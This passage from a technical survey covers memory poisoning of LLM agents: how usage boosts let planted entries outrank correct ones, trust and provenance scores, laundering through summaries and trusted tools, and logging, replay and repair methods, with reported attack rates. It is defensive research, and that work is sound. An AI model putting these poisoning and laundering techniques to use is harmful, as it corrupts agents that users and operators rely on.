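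The software would lose less if it counted background and interactive retrievals separately and let each count influence only searches of the same kind. The restart instructions would then rank well for the nightly job, and the job's thousands of searches would not affect the ranking for a user's question. A planted entry could still rise in the background ranking, so an agent that acts on its own during scheduled tasks would also need a cap on the background count.

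## Can provenance and trust scores keep planted entries down?

An access count shows how often searches returned an entry, but not whether the entry is true. Some memory systems therefore give each entry a *trust score*, usually between 0 and 1. They multiply the entry's relevance by its trust score or exclude entries whose trust score is too low.

*Content-based trust* depends on whether an entry's words include suspicious phrases, how confident they sound, or whether a language model rates them as plausible. *Source-based trust* depends on the provenance record, such as whether the text came from the user, a company database or a web page. An attacker chooses the words of a planted entry but normally can't choose the label the software gives to the channel it came through.

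Frequent use shouldn't raise either kind of trust, because recalling a claim from a web page a hundred times doesn't change its wording or source. If each recall raised trust, background checks alone could make a planted entry look reliable. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a defence in which an entry can't corroborate itself and repeated untrusted entries don't count as extra support.

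A usage boost can outweigh even a fixed trust score if the system multiplies the two. In the running example, the planted entry has a relevance of 0.70, and the legitimate one has a relevance of 0.80 and three accesses. Suppose the planted entry has a trust score of 0.8 and the legitimate one has full trust. Under the OpenClaw plugin's access boost, with equal recency, the planted entry needs 526 accesses to outrank the legitimate one, compared with 20 without trust scores. A check that retrieves it every half hour reaches 526 in 11 days.

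With a trust score of 0.2, no realistic number of accesses lets the planted entry outrank the legitimate one. But the plugin also lowers the score of an idle entry without limit, so if nobody recalls the legitimate entry, the planted one overtakes it on day 78. Excluding untrusted entries before ranking, as OpenClaw does when it promotes notes, avoids this problem.

### How existing entries weaken an attack

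*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeats the MINJA attack on an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records. All staff share one memory, and the attacker tries to make the agent return one patient's data when someone asks about another.

The researchers used one pair of patients, one question about the length of a stay in intensive care, and 50 wordings of the attack. The agent retrieved the three past exchanges with the smallest edit distance (the fewest single-character changes that turn one text into the other) to the question.

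When the memory held only planted exchanges, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 6.7% and 0%. Planting four exchanges instead of two made no significant difference. The planted exchanges mentioned both patients, so a question about one patient was closer in edit distance to the legitimate entries about that patient than to the planted ones.

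The attack recovered as the agent retrieved more entries:

| Entries retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

When the store holds six legitimate entries and four planted ones, retrieving ten entries returns all of them, so ranking can no longer keep the planted ones out. The attack still succeeded less often than it did with no legitimate entries in the store, which suggests that seeing correct examples also helps the model resist.

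Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues infer that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack. This inference relies too heavily on the number of entries, which did little to stop Zang and colleagues' attack. Even in a large system, a patient nobody has asked about yet would have few legitimate entries to compete with a planted one.

### When a language model decides what to trust

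The same researchers then built and tested their own defence, which gives each candidate entry a trust score. A guard running on the same language model as the agent judges whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question. The defence also compares the agent's answer with the correct one in the dataset, checks for dangerous code and typical attack phrasing, and can rerun the code in isolation. Only entries with a high enough score enter memory.

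At retrieval, the software lowers each entry's trust according to its age and excludes entries that fall below a threshold. It ranks the rest by text similarity and trust combined. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expected this decay to weaken planted entries over time, but it weakens legitimate ones too. If trust started at 1.0 and halved every 30 days, and the threshold were 0.5, a correct entry would drop out after a month, while one planted yesterday would have a trust of 0.98. The initial score also relies on correct answers that an agent in ordinary use wouldn't have.

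The researchers sent the agent 101 attack queries. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate entries reached the filter, which rejected all of them, including legitimate ones. The highest score was 0.4. Memory had no planted entries only because it was empty, so the decay rule had nothing to act on.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them planted and 28 legitimate, and gave all 82 a trust score of exactly 1.0. The retrieval filter, which the researchers simulated at a threshold of 0.5, removed none of them. No other threshold could separate the planted entries from the legitimate ones, because their scores were identical.

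Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues blame an overly strict configuration for the first result and the model's overconfidence for the second. Some planted instructions came with a plausible justification, and the guard treated its own confidence as a sign of safety. The two runs produced different candidates, and the results count what entered memory, not how often the agent then returned the wrong patient's data, so they can't show which model is safer. But a filter whose behavior changes this much with the model would need retesting after every upgrade.

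*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) points to the same weakness. It used a language model to estimate a claim's reliability from its phrasing. False claims stated confidently scored 0.96, and hedged ones scored 0.25. Singh wrote both the claims and the scoring method, so the test shows that an attacker can game such a score, but it doesn't measure how often attackers would fool a deployed product.

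Louck had language models rate entries for maliciousness and tried a range of blocking thresholds. The only threshold that stopped every disguised attack also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest threshold that allowed all legitimate actions, 26% of attacks succeeded.

### Limiting trust by source

Singh's remedy uses the source to set a ceiling:

r = min(provenance, content)

Here r is the reliability that the memory assigns to a claim, "provenance" is the maximum r for the channel the claim came through, and "content" is the score for its wording. Suspicious wording can lower r, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's maximum. If the maximum for web pages is 0.2, a planted claim whose wording scores 0.96 gets an r of 0.2. Averaging the two scores would give it 0.58.

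Singh's memory system, Nous, shows why this difference matters. For each fact, it stores a probability for every possible value and updates these probabilities with each new claim. If there are two possible values, a claim multiplies the odds of the value it asserts by

r / (1 − r)

If four trusted reports, each with a reliability of 0.9, support the correct value, the combined odds in its favor are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Each planted claim with a reliability score of 0.96 multiplies the odds of the false value by 24, so three make the false value more likely. With a score of 0.58, it takes 28 planted claims. A check that runs every half hour and stores the claim again each time would add that many in 14 hours.

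At 0.5, the multiplier is 1, so a claim has no effect however often the agent stores it. Below 0.5, each repetition makes the false value less likely. (With more possible values, the neutral point is lower: one third for three values.)

In Singh's simulations, an attacker planted up to 50 false claims against four trusted ones. With a ceiling of 0.2 for the attacker's channel, the attack never succeeded. Memory systems that kept the latest claim or favored confident wording failed after a single planted claim, and one that followed the majority withstood three but not ten. The protection fails for channels with a ceiling above about 0.55, and the simulation labeled every source correctly. Singh also designed the system being tested.

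Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, build provenance into the score that decides which entries a small device keeps:

score = (V − λH) / b

V is the entry's expected value for future tasks, H is its expected harm, λ sets the weight on harm, and b is the entry's size in bytes. Part of H is a provenance risk, which depends on where the entry came from, how much it resembles an instruction, and how often it has reinforced itself across sessions. Repetition therefore counts against an entry. (The paper isn't consistent on this point, since its introduction lists being "unreinforced" among the marks of a suspect entry.)

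Wu and colleagues tested this system, CURATOR, with and without the provenance term. In a simulation with four planted entries, the attack success rate was 0% with the term and 75% without it, while task accuracy hardly changed. They then repeated the comparison on two small computers that controlled robot arms and shared memories with a larger computer over a wireless link. The attack success rate was 3% with the term and 64% or 62% without it, depending on the language model. Value alone doesn't keep planted entries out, because attackers write them to look useful for the queries they target.

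Removing the term also removes the check for instruction-like wording, so the comparison doesn't show how much the source label contributes. CURATOR admits a genuine lesson from another device because the lesson doesn't read like an instruction. A planted entry written as an ordinary fact might pass for the same reason. That would be a serious gap, because Dash and colleagues' detectors did poorly on such text.

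The system also depends on accurate origin labels. When the attacker forged the origin to make planted entries look like the agent's own, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 30% with 15 planted entries. The remaining checks still helped, since four planted entries were enough for a 75% success rate without the provenance term.

### How planted text loses its label

An attacker may not need to forge an origin, because an agent's ordinary work can erase it, as in the source laundering that Zhang and colleagues describe. Louck distinguishes three forms of laundering:

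- The agent summarizes an untrusted web page and saves the summary as its own note.
- A trusted tool returns text that an attacker wrote, and the memory credits it to the tool.
- Several planted entries make the same claim and seem to corroborate one another.

In Singh's simulation, passing false claims through a trusted tool raised the attack success rate from 0% to 100%. Adding *taint tracking*, which carries the untrusted label over to everything derived from the original text, returned the rate to 0%. Singh describes taint tracking as a requirement of the defence but doesn't build it for real tools.

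Louck's system, TMA-NM, records an entry's origin when the agent writes it. An entry derived from untrusted text is also untrusted, and so is a tool's output if any of its input was untrusted. An untrusted entry can't determine a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings, unless two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail or the user approves that specific action.

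Louck compared TMA-NM with three other kinds of defence on eight language models. *Lineage* records which earlier entries each new entry came from. *Capability control* restricts what untrusted data can do within a session but assumes memory is clean. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
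| None | 84% | 68% |
| Content-based trust | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Capability control | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

Content-based trust and capability control did no better against laundering than no defence. Lineage stopped false corroboration but failed when a summary or a tool hid the origin. In a separate test on three models, Louck made lineage stricter by blocking actions whenever the origin was unclear. This cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to 0%, but attacks through text returned by trusted tools still succeeded 74% of the time. The stricter rule also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

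Louck designed TMA-NM, the benchmark and the simplified versions of the competing defences. The defences' rules largely determine which attacks get through. For example, the content-based version approves an action if two entries support it, so false corroboration defeats it by design. The zeros for TMA-NM also follow from its rules, if every origin label is correct.

Louck tested the two-source rule against compromised trusted sources. One compromised source wasn't enough to defeat it, but two independent ones succeeded in 67% of trials. Requiring three sources brought the rate back to 0%. When two compromised sources shared an upstream provider, a simple count also failed 67% of the time because it treated them as independent. A version that accounted for the shared provider blocked the attack.

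The labels also have to survive changes to the text. Louck ran TMA-NM with Mem0's store, which rewrites entries as it saves them. TMA-NM keeps a record of origins outside the store, so rewriting didn't erase it. The attack success rate fell from 50% to 0%, and the agent carried out as many legitimate actions as before.

However, TMA-NM controls actions, not ranking. A planted entry can still collect accesses, reach the top-k and push out a legitimate one. Louck acknowledges that it can also bias an answer that doesn't lead to a consequential action.

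### What the checks cost when nobody attacks

Most of what an agent stores is harmless, so a defence mainly affects ordinary use. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured this effect by running simple versions of four published types of defence on conversations from LoCoMo. Bhowmik tested each defence on 255 questions in each of three runs, with no attacks.

| Defence | What it blocked | Extra tokens |
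|---|---|---|
| Filter for suspicious phrases | nothing | 0% |
| Provenance check | nothing | 0% |
| Language model screens each message before storage | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% |
| Language model checks each retrieved entry | 2.2% of entries | 3.0% |

Using all four defences together increased token use by 4.5%. None of them caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the margins of error ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so a loss of a point or two is still possible. These results correct an earlier version of the study, which reported that checking retrieved entries reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. About two-thirds of that loss came from using a different language model in that test, and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero.

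The retrieval check withheld useful information more often than the accuracy figures show. It dropped at least one entry for 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of the dropped entries, and Bhowmik decided four unclear cases. Only two of the 50 drops were justified. Of the other 48 entries, 26 were relevant to the question, though only three of those 26 drops turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

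The check was given neither the question nor the original conversation, so it often repeated the same mistake. It dropped each rejected entry 2.4 times on average. In a memory that counts an access only when an entry reaches the model, such mistakes would also reduce the access counts of legitimate entries and lower their rank in later searches.

Bhowmik's test doesn't measure the harm provenance checks can do. LoCoMo has no source labels, so the software treated every message as coming from the user and had nothing to block. Singh's simulations suggest that the harm can be large. When true corrections arrived through a channel with a ceiling of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest setting. When there are two possible values, a claim at 0.3 multiplies the odds of the value it asserts by 0.43, so a true correction makes the memory less likely to accept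 the correct value.

TMA-NM shifts work to the user, who has to confirm any consequential action that rests on untrusted information unless two trusted sources support it. Louck doesn't measure how often users would have to do this in practice. Users who see many such requests may start approving them without reading.

### Telling a changed preference from a planted one

Suppose an assistant has recorded that a user likes detailed explanations, and a new message says the user now wants short ones. The user may have changed their mind or want short answers only for one project, but the request could also come from a planted document. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a limit for any rule that considers only the channel of the new claim and the time since something last confirmed the old one:

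F + R ≥ 1 − δ

F is the share of planted claims the rule accepts, and R is the share of genuine changes it rejects. δ measures how different planted and genuine claims look on those two features when the attacker imitates genuine ones as closely as possible, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (completely distinct). If δ is 0.3, a rule that blocks every planted claim must also reject at least 70% of genuine changes.

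No choice of threshold or half-life avoids this limit. A system can do better only by using more information, such as the user's longer history or an answer to a direct question. The theorem doesn't determine how large δ is in practice, so fixed rules may still work well where attackers can't imitate genuine changes.

CAPTURE, the researchers' own system, uses a trained model that considers the history of the user's preferences. It can keep the old preference, add or revise one, limit one to a particular context, quarantine the new claim, or ask the user. Searches can't return a quarantined claim, so its access count can't rise while it waits for confirmation. Without confirmation, the claim expires after about 14 days.

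Hossain and colleagues compared CAPTURE with simpler memories on 480 simulated conversations:

| Memory | Successful attacks | Genuine changes followed |
|---|---|---|
| Favours recent entries | 51.6% | 85.7% |
| Accepts claims only from the user's channel | 20.0% | 74.1% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% |

The source rule let through only 4.8% of attacks when planted text came directly from an outside document, compared with 7.0% for CAPTURE. But when the user pasted a planted passage into the conversation, it was labeled as coming from the user, and 43.6% of attacks succeeded. CAPTURE reduced that to 17.5%. A simpler model trained on the same examples had an overall attack success rate of 15.9% and followed 82.1% of genuine changes. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the training data rather than CAPTURE's design.

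CAPTURE's security advantage disappeared against attackers who had a copy of its trained model and could try many wordings on it. They succeeded 24.7% of the time, compared with 22.1% for an adaptive attack on the source rule, a difference that could be due to chance. CAPTURE still followed more genuine changes than the source rule did. In another test, 12 outside testers wrote their own attacks, which succeeded 18.3% of the time against CAPTURE and 26.3% against the source rule.

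CAPTURE also lowers the rank of entries that are retrieved often without affecting the answers, whereas a usage boost would raise them. To check for an effect, it drafts an answer, then removes each memory the draft cites and generates the answer again to see whether it changes. Like Oblivion's rule, this does nothing against a planted entry that succeeds in influencing the agent. CAPTURE adds about 630 milliseconds per turn in total, and the repeated generations account for the largest share.

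## How can an operator tell whether the ranking is being skewed?

Caps, exclusions and trust scores can fail without producing an error, because a search with a skewed ranking still returns plausible entries. Access counts are only totals, so an operator can't tell from a count of 340 whether users or a timer produced it. The operator needs a log of individual searches to find out what drives a ranking.

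### What the log has to record

For each search, the software should record:

- when it ran, its wording, and who or what started it (a user, a timer, another agent or a test program)
- the relevance of each returned entry, each boost as a separate number, and the final rank
- the same numbers for the candidates that missed the top-k
- the source of each entry and any earlier entries that went into it
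- whether the answer used the entry

An operator who also logs the candidates that missed the top-k can see what the search would have returned under a different rule. The log takes little storage. If an agent runs 48 background checks and answers five questions a day, and each triggers one search with 50 candidates, the log grows by 2,650 rows a day, or just under a million a year.

Retrieval and use need separate fields because an agent often retrieves an entry without using it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 attack cases on each of 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and language model. On average, the agent recalled the attacker's content in 76.1% of cases and adopted it in 53.7%. Judging use takes a lot of work, so an operator might do it only for a sample of answers and for entries that other checks flag.

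An operator has to have the record of sources in place before anything goes wrong. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair an agent's memory by tracing what a faulty entry influenced. The method requires the agent's software to record which memories went into each claim, plan, action and new entry. If a link is missing, the repair can miss a contaminated entry, and a false link can make it discard good work.

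### How much of an entry's boost comes from a timer?

A high share of accesses from self-triggered queries is, by itself, weak evidence that the ranking is being skewed. In an agent that runs far more background checks than user queries, most entries that the checks return will have a high share. For example, if an entry collected 336 accesses from a half-hourly check and 4 from users in its first week, self-triggered queries would account for 99% of its accesses.

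An operator learns more by calculating the boost twice, once with all accesses and once with only users' accesses. Under the OpenClaw plugin's rule, the 340 accesses give a boost of 1.58, and the four from users give 1.16. If the entry has a relevance of 0.70, its score is 1.11 with the timer's accesses and 0.81 without them. The correct entry from the running example, with a relevance of 0.80 and three accesses, scores 0.91, so the other entry outranks it only because of the timer's accesses.

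### Is access becoming more concentrated?

An operator can also track what share of search results goes to a few entries. The operator should calculate this share from each week's new accesses, because cumulative counts change slowly and can hide a recent shift.

Background and user queries need separate figures here too. With k = 5, a half-hourly background check fills 1,680 places in the results each week. If it retrieves the same five entries every time, and users' 35 questions fill another 175 places, those five entries take at least 90% of all places from the first week, which hides any change in what users receive. If, in users' results alone, the five most frequent entries go from 40 of the 175 places (23%) in the first week to 90 (51%) in the sixth, the rise is worth investigating.

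*Remembering Is Not Enough* found that normal concentration varies widely between settings, so no general threshold for alarm exists. A rise can also have an innocent cause, such as a team asking almost entirely about a release during the week it comes out.

### Replaying searches without boosts

An operator can separate the effect of the boosts from changes in what users ask by replaying the logged searches with the boosts turned off. To do this, the operator sets every multiplied boost to 1 and every added boost to 0, then ranks the candidates again. The next table shows the result for the earlier billing example, where k is 2 and the boosts come from Mem0's Memory Decay.

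| Entry | Relevance | Boost | Score | Rank in the search | Rank in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, run the migration first | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 3 | 1 |
| B, the new cluster | 0.71 | 1.3 | 0.92 | 1 | 2 |
| C, the Tuesday meetings | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 2 | 3 |

In the replay, C drops out of the top two and A returns. So C had ranked there because of the boost it got from use, even though nobody had tampered with it. The operator now has reason to inspect C and to consider whether the boost should be strong enough to push A out of the top two.

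Patterns across many searches are more informative. With k = 5, 200 user queries fill 1,000 places. Suppose the replay fills 130 of those places differently. If 90 different entries lose them, the boosts are probably having their ordinary effect. If one entry loses 80 of them, the operator should check where it came from, when the agent stored it and which queries raised its count.

Switching off one boost at a time can miss the problem. In the running example, the planted entry has a relevance of 0.70 and 20 accesses, and the agent has just used it, while the correct entry has been idle for ten days.

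| Boosts in the replay | Planted entry | Correct entry |
|---|---|---|
| Access and recency | 0.913 | 0.683 |
| Recency only | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Access only | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| None | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Either boost is enough to keep the planted entry in front, so the correct entry returns to first place only when both are off.

A replay based on logged numbers needs no new searches. If the operator reruns the queries on the live system instead, the software must not count these searches as use. Entries written since the original search may change the results.

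The replay can't find planted entries that rank highly on relevance alone, as PipePoison's often did. It also can't bring back a legitimate entry that the software deleted before the search ran. So even if the replay changes nothing, the memory may still have been manipulated.

### Measures for known planted entries

Once an operator knows which entries are planted, after an incident or in a test, the log can show how far they spread. *Weighted Memory Tree* uses these measures:

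- *Poison retrieval rate* is the share of all entries selected for the prompt that are planted.
- *Infection persistence* is the share of planted entries that the memory can still select after its clean-up rules have run.
- *Amplification factor* is the number of times the memory selected planted entries, divided by the number of planted entries.
- *Blast radius* is the share of prompts that contain at least one planted entry.

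For example, suppose an attacker plants 10 entries, 4 of which remain selectable, and 30 of the memory's 200 selections are planted entries. The poison retrieval rate is then 15% (30/200), infection persistence is 40% (4/10) and the amplification factor is 3 (30/10).

The test covered 100 long tasks with 1,118 memory entries, 409 of them planted. It compared the complete system with three versions that each lacked one component, and with a memory that always supplies the full history. Attack success here means the share of critical reasoning steps that the planted entries compromised.

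| Version | Poison retrieval rate | Infection persistence | Amplification factor | Blast radius | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 24.6% | 100% | 6.10 | 90.6% | 99.5% |
| No retention scoring | 12.5% | 0.9% | 1.28 | 38.8% | 63.1% |
| No folding or suppression of old branches | 15.8% | 100% | 1.64 | 50.9% | 60.1% |
| Selects whole branches, not single entries | 13.9% | 0.9% | 1.98 | 66.9% | 68.0% |
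| Complete system | 9.7% | 0.9% | 0.97 | 31.5% | 41.9% |

The same improvement can look different depending on the measure. The amplification factor was 84% lower for the complete system than for the full history, but the poison retrieval rate was only 61% lower, because the complete system also selected fewer legitimate entries. Infection persistence depends only on whether the memory *could* select an entry. It was 100% for the version without folding or suppression, even though that version selected planted entries far less often than the full history did.

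These results are weak evidence of how a deployed agent would behave. More than a third of the entries were planted, and attacks still compromised 42% of critical steps in the complete system. The reported processing times, between 0.02 and 0.11 milliseconds, are much too short for a call to a language model, so the test probably simulated the agent's decisions.

The retention score also measures whether an action ran, not whether its result was true. A successful action starts at 0.75 and a failed one at 0.30. In the paper's example, a web page with a false list of authors gets 0.75 because it loaded without an error.

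### Following one planted text through many sessions

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested real agents over sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. Its 155 sequences are built from office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Of these, 93 use only one kind of task, 31 mix all four, and the other 31 repeat the mixed sequences after filling the memory with about 48 earlier conversations.

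Each session starts with an empty context window, and the software adds what it retrieves from memory to it. The attacker's only action is to add one text to one tool result. The researchers compare the memory before and after that session to identify the entries that the text produced. They can then tell whether later searches return these entries, newer entries derived from them, or both.

The table gives the results for five memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna, after the researchers tuned the planted text to each system. All tasks in a sequence came from the same field.

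| Memory system | Later sessions that retrieved planted content | Share of those that included derived entries | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Sequences in which it did so at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93.4% | 62.8% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 30.6% | 37.3% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 72.2% | 53.5% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 71.7% | 46.1% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
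| Memora | 92.8% | 52.3% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

On average, about half of the retrievals included derived entries, up from 28% before tuning. An operator who tracked only the original entry would miss much of the spread. The share may be higher in agents that write retrieved text back to memory. MemoryDojo never does this, so planted content could spread only through what the agent itself wrote or did, or what its tools returned.

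The ranking doesn't fully explain what reached the model. In one Memora run, the search results didn't include the planted entry, but they did include a harmless fact that linked to it, and the software followed the link. A log therefore needs to record everything that enters the context window and how it got there.

A test on an almost empty memory can give misleading results. On the mixed sequences, Letta retrieved planted content in 55.7% of later sessions, and the agent acted on it in 14.3% of later tasks. With the earlier conversations in memory, these rates fell to 7.9% and zero. Memora's retrieval rate fell from 74.4% to 44.2%, and the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 5.3% of later tasks. But it did so at least once in 45.2% of Memora's sequences, which matters more if a single wrong payment is enough to cause harm.

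The choice of model also matters. With Graphiti and GPT-5.4-mini, the agent retrieved planted content in 38.1% of later sessions but acted on it in only 0.3% of tasks.

Yang and colleagues compare complete memory systems, which also differ in how many entries they return. They don't test defences, isolate the effect of usage boosts or include scheduled queries. An operator checking a ranking rule therefore needs a more specific test.

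### A controlled test of a ranking rule

To run the test, an operator needs a copy of the memory store and a *marked entry*, a harmless statement with a made-up detail, such as an invented name for a cabinet in the billing team's office. The detail makes copies of the entry easier to find after the software rewrites the text. The marked entry should match a target question slightly less well than the correct entry does, and should also match a scheduled query.

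The operator then runs the same user questions twice, in the same order and at the same simulated times, first with the scheduled query off and then with it on. To see which remedy makes a difference, the operator repeats the second run once for each remedy, restoring the original copy each time and adding only that remedy.

An operator can calculate the expected results in advance. The next table uses the OpenClaw plugin's formula, with a relevance of 0.70 for the marked entry and 0.80 for the correct one. Both entries start fresh, and the correct one starts with three accesses. The scheduled query runs every 30 minutes and returns only the marked entry. Each cell gives the marked entry's score, then the correct entry's, when a user first asks the target question after 1 or 14 days.

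| Set-up | After 1 day | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled query off | 0.68 / 0.88 | 0.48 / 0.62 |
| Scheduled query on, no remedy | 0.97 / 0.88 | 1.16 / 0.62 |
| Access boost capped at 1.2 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.62 |
| At most one access counted per day | 0.75 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.62 |
| Scheduled query doesn't raise the count | 0.70 / 0.88 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| Scheduled query changes neither the count nor the last-access time | 0.68 / 0.88 | 0.48 / 0.62 |
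| Combined boost limited to 0.95–1.05 | 0.74 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.76 |

All five remedies keep the correct entry first after one day, but only the last two still do after 14 days. The other three fail because the scheduled query keeps the marked entry fresh while the correct entry's score decays.

A real run can also reveal effects that the formula leaves out, such as re-ingestion, merging and promotion. The operator should record how often ordinary questions still retrieve the right entries, because a remedy that blocks the marked entry may also bury useful ones. The test also needs more than one marked entry. If none of 20 independent marked entries gets through, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If none of 100 does, the limit falls to 3%.

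### Repairing counts, copies and displaced entries

The operator should correct the ranking rule before resetting any counts. If the operator resets every count to zero while the timer is still active, the planted entry in the running example can overtake the correct one again within two hours. Recalculating the counts from the log, excluding self-triggered queries, also preserves the record of what users needed.

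Removing the planted entry doesn't restore the entry it displaced, because that entry's score has decayed in the meantime. The replay shows which entries would have been in the top-k without the boosts, and the operator can restore those entries' last-access times. If the software has deleted them, the operator needs a backup to recover them.

The operator also has to remove copies and summaries of the planted entry. *MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system that follows the recorded links from a withdrawn entry, withdraws beliefs derived from it, and quarantines summaries until it can rebuild them from the remaining sources. The system can't find copies whose origin wasn't recorded, and it can only flag actions that the agent can't undo, such as a refund.

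Wang and colleagues compared several repair methods on 150 constructed failures in shopping, travel and customer support. Planted entries were the main cause of 42 of these failures. Each method received a list of the faulty entries. The third column gives the share of repaired cases that failed again when the researchers repeated the user's last request with the repaired memory.

| Repair | Correct answer restored | Failed again | Legitimate entries kept | Model calls per case |
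|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete all retrieved entries | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Trace dependencies and rerun the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Trace dependencies and rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

Tracing restored the most answers, but more than a quarter of its repairs didn't last. Rerunning nearly every step made repairs last much better but used about four times the resources. The experiment provides little evidence about removing copies, because the method quarantined no derived entries in these 150 cases. It keeps a derived entry if a trusted source supports it, even if the source supports only part of it, and 141 of the 143 candidates passed this check.

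When an agent cleans up its own memory, it often loses legitimate entries. Chen and colleagues gave agents with poisoned memories a general request to repair them. The agents removed or neutralized the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but they did this and kept every required legitimate memory in only 56.1%. The results for individual combinations ranged from 21% to 93%.

*memorywire* (2026) tested seven ways of cleaning a poisoned store. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64, while a set of detectors for suspicious content scored 0.036. No automatic method could remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise legitimate entry without also destroying the useful fact, so such entries need human review.

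### Repair without a list of planted entries

DREAM, a method from Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, tries to repair a memory without being told which entries are planted. It adds a little random noise to each entry's vector and calculates a stability score R with three terms:

- the cosine similarity between the original vector and the noisy one
- a measure of whether the noisy vector is still closer to the original than to the average of all vectors in the store
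- a "coherence" value calculated from the first similarity

DREAM treats an entry as suspicious if its R is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the store's mean. It then lowers the entry's weight, and later searches multiply the entry's relevance by that weight.

In a test with an agent that answers questions about health records, the DREAM defence cut the AgentPoison attack's success rate at the retrieval stage from 100% to 2.1%, while the best of four other defences cut it to 74.9%. With DREAM, the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions also rose from 70.8% to 85.0%. Against the MINJA attack, DREAM cut the success rate from 90.7% to 1.6%. On general-knowledge questions, MINJA still succeeded 12.0% of the time against DREAM, while a language model that screened the retrieved entries reduced its success rate to zero.

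DREAM assumes that most entries are legitimate, because it compares each one with the rest of the store. Suppose all legitimate entries have the same R and all planted ones have the same lower R. The planted entries then fall below the threshold only if they make up less than 61% of the store. Above that share, they pull the mean down so far that DREAM flags nothing. A large, established memory is unlikely to reach that share, but a new one would if four of its five entries were planted.

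The threshold can also flag legitimate entries. If the values of R follow a bell curve, about 21% of entries fall below it even when nobody has attacked the store. A second signal, based on past use, protects some of them. It rises when an entry is retrieved for a successful task, and at 0.9 it cuts the rate of decay by 90%. A planted entry that a scheduled check keeps retrieving could get the same protection if the check usually succeeds.

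It is also unclear why the noise should expose planted entries. Liu and colleagues use noise of equal strength in every direction, which on average turns vectors of the same length by the same amount, whatever the text means. If a memory scales its vectors to a common length, as many do, the first and third terms can't separate planted entries from legitimate ones, and only the comparison with the store's average could.

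The results also depend on the base decay rate, but with no steady trend. In the health-records test, the retrieval-stage success rate was 2.1% with a decay rate of 0.6, 100% with 0.7 and 0.8, and 2.1% again with 0.9. An operator would need to test DREAM with marked entries on a copy of the store before letting it change the weights of real ones.
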